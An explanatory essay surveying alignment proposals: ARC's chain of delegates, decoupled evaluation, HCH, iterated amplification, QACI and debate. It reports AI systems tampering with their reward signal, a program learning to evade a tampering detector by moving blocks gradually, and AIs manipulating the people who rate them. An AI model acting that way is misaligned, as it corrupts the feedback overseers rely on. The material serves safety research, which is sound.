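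Abstract conclusions may be enough for many purposes. A traffic planner can forecast that commuters in twenty years will dislike a closed bridge without knowing who any of them will be. But the definition lets the owner choose an unusual delegate whom the AI may not understand. Using probability distributions helps somewhat, because she can then choose only among mixtures of futures that the AI might bring about, and improbable people make up little of any mixture.

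The reader also asked how to get a verdict from the last delegate, who is busy with their own life and isn't thinking about whether an AI should have locked a door decades earlier. The AI could predict what a copy of the delegate would say if the copy were put in a virtual room and told about the decision. But the copy would know it wasn't in the real world, so the 2012 problem would return.

Christiano's answer was to ask each person only about their own future, much as people give instructions to an assistant. Suppose that in one possible future, a town asks its AI to stop a neighbour from damming the river, but the AI can't because ten years earlier it spent everything on making the townspeople comfortable. In another, the AI saved and bought land upstream, so it succeeds when the townspeople ask. The people in each future say what they want without comparing the two futures, and today's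 AI learns from the difference that it should save. Christiano calls this "backing up" to an earlier choice.

Christiano didn't think a strict version of this could work. The townspeople may grow wiser and realise that something in their past was bad. If they say so, the AI may bring about a different past, and they will never exist. Self-interested people might therefore keep quiet, or look for signs of which future is theirs and rate it highly. Today's AI would then lose its reason to save, because every future would get a good report. Christiano thought most rival designs had similar trouble, and that those which seemed to avoid it were vague about what "values" meant. Even so, the 2021 design has brought back the worry that deliberators will put their own existence first, and it now arises even if they don't suspect that they are hypothetical.

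### Holding influence in trust

While the delegates grow wiser, the AI acts as their trustee. ARC assumes that the AI can gain influence while keeping people safe, and that people will let it wait for their decisions. Christiano earlier called these assumptions "strategy stealing", a term from game theory, where a player can sometimes do as well as an opponent by copying the opponent's strategy. Here an AI that serves people would copy whatever a ruthless AI would do to gain influence, and hold the gains for its owners.

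If the assumptions are true, the main thing the AI needs to know about future people is that they will be unhappy if they end up with no power, which is not hard to predict. Following a long chain of delegates shouldn't be much harder, since a ruthless AI faces a similar problem: it has to plan for later copies of itself that gather resources for still later copies. ARC adds that an AI has to look far ahead only if it is competing with another AI that does. People lose nothing by relying on an AI that can't plan for the distant future if no other AI can either.

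ARC also assumes that the AI can reason about what people want at least as well as ARC does in its report, and that the people in the chain can reason about their situation equally well. Current language models make the first assumption look more plausible than it did in 2021. The second is demanding because it must hold for every delegate on every day.

The copying argument works best when looking after people takes a fixed amount of resources, because that amount matters less as total resources grow. It is weaker if looking after people slows growth. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources, and the ruthless one grows by 10% a year while the other, which must feed and protect people, grows by 9%. After 50 years the second holds 39% of the total, and after 200 years it holds 14%. A rival with no people to protect might also attack the other AI's people, who need clean air and food, instead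 of competing for resources. ARC gives no argument that keeping people safe would take few resources.

### A thousand handovers

Small errors may build up along the chain. If sound judgment survives each daily step with probability 0.999, and the steps are independent, it survives 1,000 steps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and ten years with probability about 0.03. For a 90% chance of surviving ten years, the daily chance of failure could be no more than about 1 in 35,000.

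ARC replies that ordinary life works the same way. Everyone makes choices today that affect who they will be tomorrow, and trusts that person to carry on. An AI that acts on such choices leaves people free to change as cautiously as they would have without it. They can also build any tool they might otherwise have built, so if they can't work out what is good, ARC sees little hope that anyone could.

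This is a fair answer to someone who thinks the chain is unusually dangerous, but it doesn't raise the 0.03, and what happens after a failure is also different. When one person's judgment goes wrong in ordinary life, other people limit the damage, whereas a powerful AI might act tonight on the predicted opinion of a delegate whose judgment failed partway along the chain. The owner has some protection, because tomorrow the AI can start again from the real person instead of its prediction of her, which corrects the AI's mistakes about her but not her own mistakes.

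The figure of 0.999 is illustrative, and the assumption of independence matters as much as the number. If nearly all the danger came from a few bad decisions early on, a chain that survived its first year might be safe for centuries. The calculation also assumes that errors are permanent, but people can recover from bad ideas. The table therefore compares the original case with one where, on any day, a delegate with poor judgment has a 1% chance of choosing someone whose judgment is sound again, and with one where a tenth of the errors are permanent.

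| Chance that judgment is sound after | No correction | 1% daily chance of correction | The same, but one error in ten is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Ten years | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| A century | about 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.91 | 0.03 |

Even slow correction greatly changes the result. In the middle column, recovery takes 100 days on average, but the chance of sound judgment never falls below about 0.91. In the last column, the permanent errors happen on average once in 10,000 days of sound judgment, and after a century they bring the chance back down to 0.03.

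An error is likely to be permanent when it affects how a delegate chooses a successor. A delegate who wrongly believes that a bridge is safe may still choose a successor who goes and checks, but one who joins a sect that treats doubt as a vice will choose another believer and think it a good choice.

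## Keeping the AI from shaping the people who judge it

ARC's 2021 report describes a problem it calls subtle manipulation. A delegate may pass the owner's checks even after spending the afternoon with a skilled manipulator, or after catching a virus that slowly changes a person's values but causes no symptoms that anyone would notice within a day. In both cases the delegate goes on to choose successors, and years later the last of them gives the verdict the manipulator wanted.

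Narrow elicitation doesn't expose manipulation, because the AI may attribute to chance anything people can't model, including a method of persuasion they don't understand. More ambitious elicitation would reveal any influence the owner wouldn't approve of, but ARC doubted that its methods could achieve this, so it looked for protection that would work even if nobody ever recognised the manipulation.

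### One advertisement in a thousand

Suppose a woman watches a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make as many paperclips as possible. Five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends her time making them. An observer who watched her think it over would notice nothing wrong. An AI that aims at whatever she concludes on reflection has no reason to warn her about the advertisement, because its effect is good by the standards she ends up with.

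Beforehand, though, she might have seen any of 1,000 advertisements, and she had no strong preference among them. Suppose this one leads her to score a world full of paperclips at 100, and each of the others leads her to score it at 0. The manipulated viewer says 100, but the average over all the people she might have become is

(1 × 100 + 999 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.1.

If the AI uses the average, any alternative that scores even 1 will beat the paperclips. Nobody has to work out how the advertisement changes people, or even notice that it does. ARC relies on manipulation being rare by default, since an advertisement with this effect is unlikely to come up unless somebody selects it very carefully.

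*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) similarly relies on rarity. It studies AI systems whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. A system that seeks the highest reward it can observe may settle where the signal is wrong. One that chooses partly at random among high-reward situations can do better, provided that the good situations greatly outnumber those where the signal is wrong.

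Averaging can also discount good arguments, because they can be rare too. If one library book in 1,000 would convince the woman that fish suffer, and its argument is sound, the average gives that book no more weight than the paperclip advertisement. This problem should be smaller if she has decades to think, because she may come across a sound argument in many places, whereas a trick that depends on ten particular seconds of film probably won't turn up twice. The extra time helps less with sound arguments that are hard to find and tricks that spread.

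### What the marketer might have done instead

The average is 0.1 only if the AI includes the 999 advertisements that the marketer didn't run. Suppose it considers only its own options, such as locking the owner's door or leaving it unlocked. The marketer shows her the same film in both cases, she comes to love paperclips either way, and the average is 100. To protect her, the AI has to consider what other people could have done, and predict what she would have thought in five years if she had seen an advertisement for soap.

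An AI that plans by comparing its own possible actions already makes predictions of this kind, but they are much harder to make about somebody who is also weighing options, such as a marketer or a later copy of the AI. An AI that never suspects a marketer can't defend anyone against him, but ARC thinks the AI is more likely to know that somebody is trying to sell paperclips and be unable to list the advertisements he considered. Similarly, a spectator who can't follow a card trick still knows that the magician chose the card and that a fair shuffle would rarely have produced it. ARC hopes the AI can reason in this general way to estimate what the woman would otherwise have believed, which it considers plausible but far from certain. It had seen no other approach to alignment that needed counterfactuals for similar reasons.

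Somebody also has to decide how much each possibility counts. If the list contains ten soap advertisements and 990 slightly different cuts of the paperclip film, all of them effective, the average is 99. Weighting each film by how likely the marketer was to run it would be even worse, because a competent marketer almost certainly runs one that works. ARC says formalizing the idea raises many complications, and it doesn't propose weights.

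### When most worlds lead to bad judgment

People are adapted to air of a certain composition and pressure. ARC imagines that slightly different air does them no obvious harm but slowly ruins their judgment. By the time the damage is large, it affects judgments about matters so unfamiliar that an observer from today can't tell that anything is wrong. Suppose the AI considers 1,000 mixtures of air, one of which is ordinary air. People who breathe ordinary air score some worthless project at 0, and people who breathe any of the other 999 mixtures score it at 100. The average is 99.9. The arithmetic is the same as for the advertisements, but here the outlier is correct.

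It would hardly help if people in bad air made random mistakes instead of all making the same one. Suppose they score every project at random from 0 to 100, while people in ordinary air give a good project 90 and a bad one 10. The scores from people in ordinary air separate the two projects' averages by only 0.08, but the random scores typically shift each average by about 0.9.

ARC replies that the average should be a presumption, which a good argument can override. The AI needn't know why strange air harms people. It can reason that people probably think best in the conditions they are adapted to, and give more weight to the world most like those conditions. ARC rejects the simpler rule of trusting whatever would have happened by default, because the default may include the marketer. It also suggests that AI systems could shield people from some changes, or agree with one another to change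 things slowly.

This is sensible advice about air, since everyone knows what ordinary air is. It helps less with conditions that have no ordinary version, such as living with a machine that predicts your opinions. ARC sees the problem as a general challenge of rapid technological change, which people would face however they chose an AI's goal. That is true, but other designs wouldn't necessarily make the opinions of people in strange conditions the AI's standard.

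### Having people in one future judge another

The marketer is an outsider, but the AI may also have a reason to change people's minds. ARC wants it to gather influence for people while they deliberate, and to measure its success by how happy future people are with the result, since they will understand events better than anyone can today. But making money in a competitive economy is hard, and it may be easier for the AI to make people content with very little.

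Suppose an AI manages a village's savings. In world A it invests them well, and the villagers rate the result 70. In world B it loses most of the money but teaches the villagers to expect little, and they rate the result 95. If the villagers in each world judge their own world, the AI will prefer B.

ARC's remedy is decoupled evaluation, in which people judge a world only if its events could not have influenced them. Villagers in A judge B, and villagers in B judge A. Each group learns about the other world by asking today's AI to predict what would happen there. The villagers in A see that B's savings are gone and give B a score of 20. The villagers in B are easy to please and give A a 90. Teaching the villagers in B to expect little therefore does not raise B's score.

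ARC describes this as a special case of "decoupled RL" (reinforcement learning), which it credits to 2018 work by the AI researcher Tom Everitt. The idea already appears in the 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues, which shows why an AI can't always correct bad feedback by reasoning about it. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because this short-circuits its reward sensor. From the readings alone, the robot can't tell whether the shower reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the other way round. For every theory of the true rewards, there is a mirror-image theory that replaces each reward r with 1 − r, changes the sensor's faults to match, and predicts the same readings. A strategy that does well under one theory does badly under the other. If the robot can't rule out any theory, its worst-case loss is at least half that of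 the worst possible strategy.

Feedback about other situations can help, because the robot can then compare sources. If five people in different rooms report on whether standing in the shower is useful, and at most two of them are unreliable, the majority will be right. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) concludes that an AI can infer what people really value from rich enough feedback of this kind, even if some of it is corrupt. The paper leaves open how rich the feedback has to be.

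Everitt and Hutter also compare ways to score a plan with a component that learns from human feedback. Suppose the AI knows that people condemn stealing, but the component hasn't learned this yet. If the AI uses only the feedback it already has, it gains nothing by corrupting later feedback, but it may steal. If it uses the feedback that it expects after carrying out the plan, it can foresee that people will object, but it also has a reason to look for plans that would corrupt their feedback. A third option is

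score of a plan = Σ P(people would give feedback d if the AI followed a default policy) × (rating of the plan after learning from d),

summed over the possible feedback d. The plan can't affect the feedback used to judge it. The default policy must be one that the AI hasn't chosen for its effect on the score. Otherwise, the AI could prepare people in one world to praise another.

The disadvantage is that people might never say anything useful about the plan while the AI follows the default policy, and the AI can't ask them. Everitt and Hutter suggest a default policy that explores at random or seeks knowledge. ARC's judges have an advantage here because they can ask today's AI about the world they are judging.

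Judges from outside a world can still misjudge what they learn about it. One of Armstrong's marketing worlds impresses anyone who looks at it, so it would also impress a judge from another world. In the DeepMind team's loan experiment, slanted summaries influenced a fixed copy of the model that took no part in the training. Decoupled evaluation removes the AI's reason to alter a world's inhabitants so that they praise it, but the AI still has a reason to make the world look good from outside.

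### Asking about an action the program doesn't take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tested a simpler form of decoupling. At each step, their program independently samples two actions from its current policy. It carries out one and asks its supervisor to judge the other, and training uses only the supervisor's judgment.

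Suppose the program can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which she rates 0. Tampering also adds 10 to any rating the program receives at that step. If she rates the action the program takes, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the program learns to tamper. Now suppose she instead rates a separately chosen action, and the program tampers with probability p. The average rating is then 1 + 10p when she is asked about working and 10p when she is asked about tampering. Working's average rating is 1 higher for any p, so the program learns to work. Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering doesn't change the average training update when it shifts all ratings equally.

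They tried this in a simulated 3D building, where a program collects small apples worth 1 point and a large apple worth 10. The distance between two blocks in the building records the program's feedback as a number, so the program can change that number by moving a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number was ever wrong by more than 10.

| What the program learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
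|---|---|---|
| Rewards it could alter | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came before decoupling. The programs trained on approval were short-sighted, like those trained with MONA, so they had no incentive to seek out blocks. They gathered apples and tampered only when they came across a block. Decoupling then cut tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for the program that gained nothing from tampering. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

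The detector's failure supports ARC's decision not to depend on recognising manipulation. In the researchers' first check, the detector caught all the tampering by a program that hadn't trained against it, but a program trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The supervisor in the decoupled runs didn't try to detect tampering.

That supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do. Decoupling may make their job harder, because they have to imagine the results of an action the program never takes. The assumption that tampering shifts all ratings equally is also too strong for many real cases, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a persuasive film that makes the supervisor love advertising will raise her rating of advertising but do little for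 her rating of bookkeeping.

Suppose tampering adds 10 only when the question is about tampering. Questions about working bring 1, and questions about tampering bring 10p on average. The program learns to work if p is below 0.1 and to tamper if p is above 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling still protects against such actions while the program rarely takes them, but they leave the proof to later work. As with the advertisements, the protection depends on manipulation being rare at the start.

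In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues' MONA experiments applied short-sighted training on approval to language models. Their method rates the action the model actually takes, so the experiments don't show whether a separate question would stop a language model from misleading its rater in a single step.

### Judges who prefer their own world

The supervisor in the apple experiment had no stake in her answers, but a villager comparing two possible worlds does, because the villager exists in only one of them. Christiano warned that in any version of decoupled RL, people might rate their own world much higher than the alternatives.

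This does no harm if everyone is equally biased. Suppose world A deserves 80 and world B deserves 40, and villagers take 30 points off any world but their own. B's villagers give A 50 and A's villagers give B 10, so A still wins. But suppose the AI in B has taught its villagers that nowhere could be better than home. They now take 60 points off A, while A's villagers take only 10 off B. A gets 20 and B gets 30, so B wins. The AI has still helped B by changing B's villagers, because they now mark A down more.

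People may also hide an early mistake so that the AI won't choose a different past in which they never exist. Christiano thinks regret about their own early deliberation is a problem for any approach, but the problem is more specific to this design when people regret what the AI did and claim to be happy anyway. That claim removes the AI's reason to save resources for them, and Christiano feared that designers could restore that reason only by giving up the decoupling.

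One way to deal with unequal bias is to have the same judges, from a third world, rate both A and B. If they are equally reluctant to prefer either world to their own, they will lower both scores by the same amount. They also have no reason to hide a mistake in A's past, since their own existence doesn't depend on it. But their values may differ from those of everyone in A and B. If they come from a world where people prize solitude, they might give a crowded, happy town a score of 20, although every resident would give it 80 after careful thought. ARC lists this among the serious complications, but still thinks the basic idea can probably work.

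The judges could try to apply the residents' values instead of their own, much as Railton's informed adviser considers what his actual self needs. They would then have to decide whether the residents love crowds only because the AI taught them to, and subtle manipulation is hard to recognise from outside. This would be easier if all the worlds had split recently, because the people in them would still be nearly the same. But if the worlds split only a few days ago, it may be too early to tell whether the AI invested the village's savings well or lost them.

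## Starting further rounds of reflection

People may need more time if they would otherwise judge a world too early, or if they have all the facts but don't yet know what to make of them. The volunteer in Christiano's 2012 design could reflect for as many rounds as she liked, but she had to organise them herself. Two later designs build further rounds into the definition. In HCH, a person who finds a question too hard asks copies of himself, who may ask further copies. In QACI, a person spends a week on a question and can end the week by requesting that it be run again, with her notes available from the start.

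### Humans consulting HCH

HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which he first posted in January 2016, imagines that Hugh has a question-answering machine. It answers any question Q exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine:

HCH(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q when he can consult HCH.

The name appears on both sides of the definition because Hugh's helper is another Hugh with the same helper. Christiano called this the best way he knew to define "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he thought it had many problems.

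One reader couldn't see how this would ever produce an answer. If Hugh responds to every question by asking the machine the same question, so does every copy, and nobody does any work. Another reader replied that Hugh needs a better habit. He should answer the questions he can and split the others into easier ones. A designer can also guarantee an end by limiting the number of levels:

HCH₀(Q) = Hugh's answer on his own,

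HCHₙ(Q) = Hugh's answer when he can consult HCHₙ₋₁.

Suppose Hugh has an hour to say whether a town should flood a valley to make a reservoir. There are four levels of copies below him, and everyone above the bottom level asks five subquestions. Hugh asks how much water the town will need in thirty years, what the dam would cost, what the people in the valley would lose, which animals live there, and where else the town could get water. The copy asked about future needs asks about homes, farms, factories, leaks and rainfall. Two levels below the copy asked about farms, a copy on the bottom level gets a question as small as how much a dairy cow drinks in a day, and answers it alone.

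With one person at the top and 5, 25, 125 and 625 copies on the levels below him, there are 781 people. If each works for an hour, together they do about 20 weeks of full-time work. They could still finish in about five hours if all the copies on a level work at the same time, because the longest chain has five people. The copies may repeat a lot of work, though. When Hugh splits a mathematical proof this way, different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

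Without a limit on levels, more than one set of answers may fit the definition. Suppose Hugh answers the question of whether a drug is safe by asking HCH the same question and repeating its reply. A machine that answers yes and a machine that answers no would then both satisfy the definition. One reader suggested a worse case, in which a message brainwashes whoever reads it into giving that same message as their own answer. Christiano agreed that the definition may allow bad solutions and that designers would have to work to rule them out. A limit on levels removes the ambiguity, because the people at the bottom answer without help and everything else follows from their answers. But a harmful message could still start at the bottom and be passed up through the levels.

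HCH doesn't specify what the deliberators judge. The user chooses the top-level question, which could be how good a whole world-history is or how good it would be for an AI to take a particular action now. HCH also supplies no facts beyond what Hugh remembers and what the question contains, so if Hugh has never seen a survey of the valley, his 780 copies haven't seen one either.

### Training a model to replace the copies

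Nobody can employ 780 copies of Hugh, let alone freeze each one while he waits for replies. Iterated amplification is a way to train an AI system to stand in for them. Developers start by training a model, M₀, to predict Hugh's answers when he works alone. Hugh then answers harder questions with the help of five calls to M₀, and the developers train M₁ to predict those answers. Next he works with M₁, and so on:

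Mₙ = a model trained to predict Hugh's answers when he can consult Mₙ₋₁.

If training were perfect, M₄ would give in one step the answer that all 781 people would reach. Each new training example takes only an hour of the real Hugh's time and five calls to a model.

Developers could instead ask a model to predict directly what the ideal tree of Hughs would say. Christiano thinks that would generally give better predictions but be harder to implement. He also describes a version in which a learning system looks for the answer that Hugh would rate highest after consulting the same system, and another in which a market predicts what Hugh will say. None of these can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market it is built from. He guessed that the version that looks for highly rated answers could probably match its learner, but that the other two probably couldn't match their predictor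 and market. He also thought that if Hugh is guarded about the replies he accepts, the system is more likely to reflect his interests but will be less capable.

### Judgments that may not come apart

A reader asked Christiano for the hardest problem that ten levels of people could solve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Together they would have 1,111,111,111 days of thought, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that this would be roughly enough time to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass along pointers (short labels that refer to information without copying it out). He added that most people aren't so optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

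Adding more people doesn't obviously help with this. To reach general relativity, somebody has to notice that free fall feels like floating and also know enough geometry to develop the idea. It is hard to see which set of day-long tasks would give one person both. Some moral judgments may be even harder. A woman who wonders whether to forgive her father can get true answers about him from five people and still need a year to decide.

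One remedy is to let Hugh keep talking to the same helper. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a version in which every reply includes a pointer to the helper's new state. Hugh can send follow-up messages to the helper in his current state or an earlier one, and can pass the pointer to somebody else. Nobody can return a real person to an earlier point in a conversation, though this is easy with software. A helper who has answered a hundred follow-ups has also been thinking for much longer than a day, so his work is no longer a short task that developers can easily collect examples of.

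Experiments have gone best on tasks whose parts have right answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested iterated amplification on algorithmic problems such as finding the shortest path through a network. A simple program played Hugh's part, so the researchers knew beforehand how to split each problem. The models learned to solve the problems without seeing correct answers to them.

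Books are a better test of the objection. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise short passages, then to summarise the summaries until only one remained. The final summaries matched human ones in quality for about 5% of books. Part of the difficulty is that a detail in chapter two may matter only because of something in chapter thirty, which the summariser of chapter two hasn't read.

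In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) split the Tower of Hanoi puzzle into more than a million single moves. Copies of a language model voted on each move, and the system finished without a mistake. This is impressive evidence that splitting can control errors over a very long task. But mathematicians already knew how to split that puzzle, and nobody has a comparable method for deciding how much the animals in a valley matter.

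### The same week with a different question

QACI, which Tamsin Leake of the alignment group Orthogonal developed in 2022 and 2023, gives one person more time with the whole problem. The letters stand for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Somebody generates a large random file on the computer of a person, say Nora, who has a fixed time to read it and save a reply. Leake, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, suggests about a week. Nora's reply to random data is worth nothing in itself. But the two files mark a place in history where a question went in and an answer came out, and they make it possible to define

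QACI(q) = what Nora would have written by the end of that week if the file had contained q.

The designers launch the AI only after the real week is over, so it can't affect that week. An AI that could question Nora directly would have a reason to manipulate her or her computer.

In the formal version, the opening question is something like "return a good scoring of actions". Nora can't do that in a week, so she writes a formula instead of a final answer, and the formula can itself contain QACI:

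QACI("Round 2. Here is what I worked out last time: …").

Her answer is now defined as whatever she would have written if the file had contained that message. In round 2 it is Monday again, and she doesn't remember round 1. She opens the file, finds notes in her own style, spends the week improving them, and starts round 3. After 1,000 rounds she has put in about 19 years of work, although she began each round in the same state on the same Monday morning.

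In a simpler version, each answer becomes the next question until an answer begins with a phrase such as "okay, i'm done for sure". With a formula, she can instead start several rounds at once, give each a different line of enquiry, and have a later round compare the results. She can also put a huge calculation in the formula, so the next file already contains the result.

### What the last answer returns

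The last answer is a scoring function over actions, according to Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. It gives a number to each thing the AI could do. Nora therefore doesn't have to choose an action herself, or rank whole world-histories. Leake's first account, in 2022, did ask for a utility function, but Leake and Persson saw no advantage in requiring one. In the simplest version, the AI looks for the action a with the highest value of

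S(a) = Σ P(h) × sₕ(a).

Here h is a hypothesis about what the universe is like and where Nora's files are in it, P(h) is the weight given to h, and sₕ is the scoring function she would end up with if h were true.

This is a form of action approval, but the action is much larger than the steps Hugh rates for Arthur. Leake's AI produces one output, perhaps a computer command, and then halts. She expects the command to build and start a better AI. A rule that scores such commands must account for everything the better AI might do, so Nora gets little of the safety that comes from rating small steps.

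In the first round, she knows only what she knew that Monday. She can learn more in later rounds, because Leake and Persson give her formula access to the hypothesis about the universe. The formula can run that universe forward, extract a fact and write it into the next file. In an earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the person receives a hypothesis and a proposed action, and returns a function that scores the action. She also chooses the decision theory. As in the 2012 design, the AI sends her no reports that it could falsify, but someone has to work out how to find a fact such as the depth of a valley in a simulated universe.

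The outcome also depends on Nora's values. *orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* acknowledges that if the people in the interval wanted diamonds instead of anything humane, QACI would produce an AI that maximizes diamonds.

### Finding Nora in a model of physics

The AI's goal refers to Nora through the random file, which is so large that it is unlikely to occur anywhere else. The goal contains no description of her, her computer or the Earth. Leake and Persson define this reference with a pair of programs. One separates the state of the world into the file and everything else, and the other puts the world back together with a different file of the same length. A pair gets more weight if its programs are simple and run quickly, and if the altered world shares more of its past with the original. Another pair finds Nora's answer. Nobody has to model her brain, because the altered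 world already includes her.

These programs can find the wrong copy of the file, either one that occurs by chance somewhere in the universe or one that another intelligence planted to influence the AI. Leake hopes that the accidental cases will cancel out. Suppose the correct location has only 10% of the weight, and Nora's function gives a safe action 0.8 and a harmful one 0.3. The other 90% is noise that gives each action 0.5 on average. The safe action scores higher, 0.53 to 0.48. Now suppose a hostile AI controls 20% of the weight, in place of some of the noise, and gives the safe action 0 and the harmful one 1. The harmful action then scores higher, 0.58 to 0.43.

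Noise may be more dangerous than this example suggests. Among a vast number of outputs, the highest score may be mostly due to error, as in Armstrong's search through worlds.

Leake and Persson propose several defences against planted copies. The formula selects the matching answer closest in time to the question, since a hostile AI would probably appear later. Nora's computer adds a signature that should take more computation than the AI can manage. The designers also collect a large body of data after the question exists and before they launch the AI, and the formula requires the question to come before that data. Leake and Persson also consider replacing the average with a bargaining rule that gives threats less influence. The rough sketch suggests asking people to compare two actions in both orders, so some of the noise cancels. Leake still lists the problem as open, and she doesn't know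 whether an alien intelligence could use the many branches of quantum physics to forge any file people might create.

One reader of the dialogue thought an AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent to do any of this, and preferred a plan that starts working when systems are weaker. Leake answers the computational difficulty much as the 2012 design was defended, by saying that the AI only has to make good guesses and could ask people for help. That makes the task look less hopeless, but it doesn't show how good the guesses must be before anyone acts on them.

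### What a file can carry

A one-gigabyte file holds about 170 million English words. At 250 words a minute, Nora could read 600,000 words in a 40-hour week, well under 1% of the file. If each round added an hour's reading to the notes, by round 41 she would spend the whole week reading and have no time to contribute anything. So she has to condense the notes or include a program that finds the parts she needs.

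Notes can preserve a proof or a list of failed ideas well, but they are much worse at preserving experience. In one round, Nora might spend the week at a hospice and come to think differently about pain. She can write down her new opinion, but the Nora who reads it in the next round has never been to the hospice. If she reads advice in the notes to go and see for herself, she'll spend her week there too. By contrast, in ARC's chain of delegates, someone who chooses her own self from a day later as her delegate keeps her memories.

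But forgetting keeps Nora from drifting slowly into someone the designers would never have chosen, because each round begins with the person they picked. Any change in her views has to come from that week's events or from the file, where she can examine it. She also comes to each round straight from ordinary life, which should make her less likely than the 2012 volunteer to stop caring about the real world. She'll know that she is probably hypothetical, but Leake thinks some people understand this well enough to act for the sake of the real world anyway.

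### Mistakes that spread

Even rare errors can spoil a large tree of work. Suppose each of the 781 people in the reservoir example has a 1% chance of making a mistake, and any mistake ruins the final answer. The chance of a sound answer is 0.99⁷⁸¹, or about 0.0004. If everyone instead asks three helpers each subquestion and accepts the majority's answer, the chance rises to about 0.988, but the tree then needs 54,241 people.

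Leake has a similar remedy for QACI. One of her characters asks what happens if a truck hits the person during one of the weeks, or if strange ideas take hold because they spread easily. The reply is that Nora can set up large networks of overlapping rounds, so that in a later round she can notice when an answer makes no sense and work from the others.

This deals well with trucks but less well with persuasive ideas, because the calculation above assumes that errors are independent. If three copies of Nora read the same bad argument, it will probably convince all three. Over many rounds, notes that make readers want to pass them on will tend to survive, whether or not they are true. She could start some branches without the notes and see whether they reach the same conclusions. That would expose errors that depend on the notes, but not errors she tends to make by herself.

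Someone else might also launch a dangerous AI during one of the imagined weeks, and that AI could then write Nora's answer. The risk doesn't grow as it would over 19 real years, because every round covers the same week. But a different file makes Nora act differently, which may affect what other people do. Leake names protection against this risk as another open problem.

### Deciding that reflection is finished

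In HCH with a fixed number of levels, the designer sets that number, and Hugh decides within that limit when he is ready to answer. QACI limits each round to a week but doesn't limit the number of rounds. Reflection ends when Nora writes a formula that produces a scoring function without calling another round.

Nora might keep starting new rounds and never finish. Leake and Persson's formula ignores answers that don't evaluate to the right kind of object, and an endless chain of rounds doesn't evaluate to anything. A hypothesis under which she goes on forever would therefore presumably contribute no scores. The AI would then act on whatever hypotheses remained, including those that had located the wrong thing, so noise could determine its decision.

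Postponement is tempting because it costs so little. A real committee that takes another year holds up everyone who is waiting for it. Nobody has to wait while Nora takes another imaginary week, so the main reason for her to stop is the risk that more reflection will make the answer worse. Suppose each round halves what is still wrong with her answer, but also has a 1% chance of ruining it for good. Its expected quality after n rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

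(1 − 0.5ⁿ) × 0.99ⁿ.

This peaks at 0.93 after six rounds and falls to 0.37 after 100. If the chance of ruin is only 0.1% per round, the peak comes after nine rounds. A much safer process justifies only a little more reflection here because little is left to correct by the later rounds. If progress on the question were slower, many more rounds would be worthwhile.

Nora doesn't know these numbers, and her lack of memory makes it easy to go on too long. If she reads "round 812, nearly there" and decides to continue, she will probably decide the same when she reads "round 813, nearly there". She could write a limit into the notes in round 1, but each later Nora could ignore it. The designers could instead impose a limit, like the fixed number of levels in HCH. That would guarantee a last round, but Nora might discover a serious mistake during it and have no time to fix it.

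## AI advisers for human judges

Nora can't catch a mistake that she makes in every round, but an adviser who thinks differently might. If the adviser is an AI, the designers have to specify how much of the judging it may do.

### Four levels of help

Suppose Nora has to judge whether a town should flood a valley to make a reservoir. If she works alone, no adviser can mislead her, but she may never learn that a third of the town's water leaks out of old pipes.

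She could instead be allowed to ask an AI factual questions, such as how much water the pipes lose, and decide for herself what the answers mean. The AI might give her false answers, and she still won't hear about anything she doesn't think to ask about. ARC's chain of delegates mostly stays at this level.

Two AI advisers argue opposite sides before the human judge decides. They can raise points she would have missed and expose each other's errors, but they may be much better at arguing than she is at judging arguments. ARC has suggested that AIs could debate whom to trust next.

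Finally, Nora could let the AI decide the verdict for her. This saves her the most work, and on factual questions it may be the most accurate choice. But if the AI's goal is whatever Nora would conclude, an AI that decides for her is choosing its own goal.

### Why the truth might win a debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to oversee AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers to a question and respond to each other, and then a person picks the winner. Each AI can improve its chances of winning by pointing out the other's mistakes.

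In the original version, the person has to judge only part of the dispute. One adviser might say the town needs the reservoir because it will run short of water. The other disputes the forecast, and after a few exchanges they disagree only about how much the pipes leak, which Nora can check. Hugh's tree of copies had 625 questions at its lowest level, and a debate follows one path down such a tree to a single question.

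The proposal relies on the claim that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A lying debater must keep its whole story consistent, while its opponent needs to expose only one false step. This is plausible when the false step is easy to find. But suppose an argument has 100 steps, and the honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step fails. If it challenges a step at random, it has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

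### Debates in front of human raters

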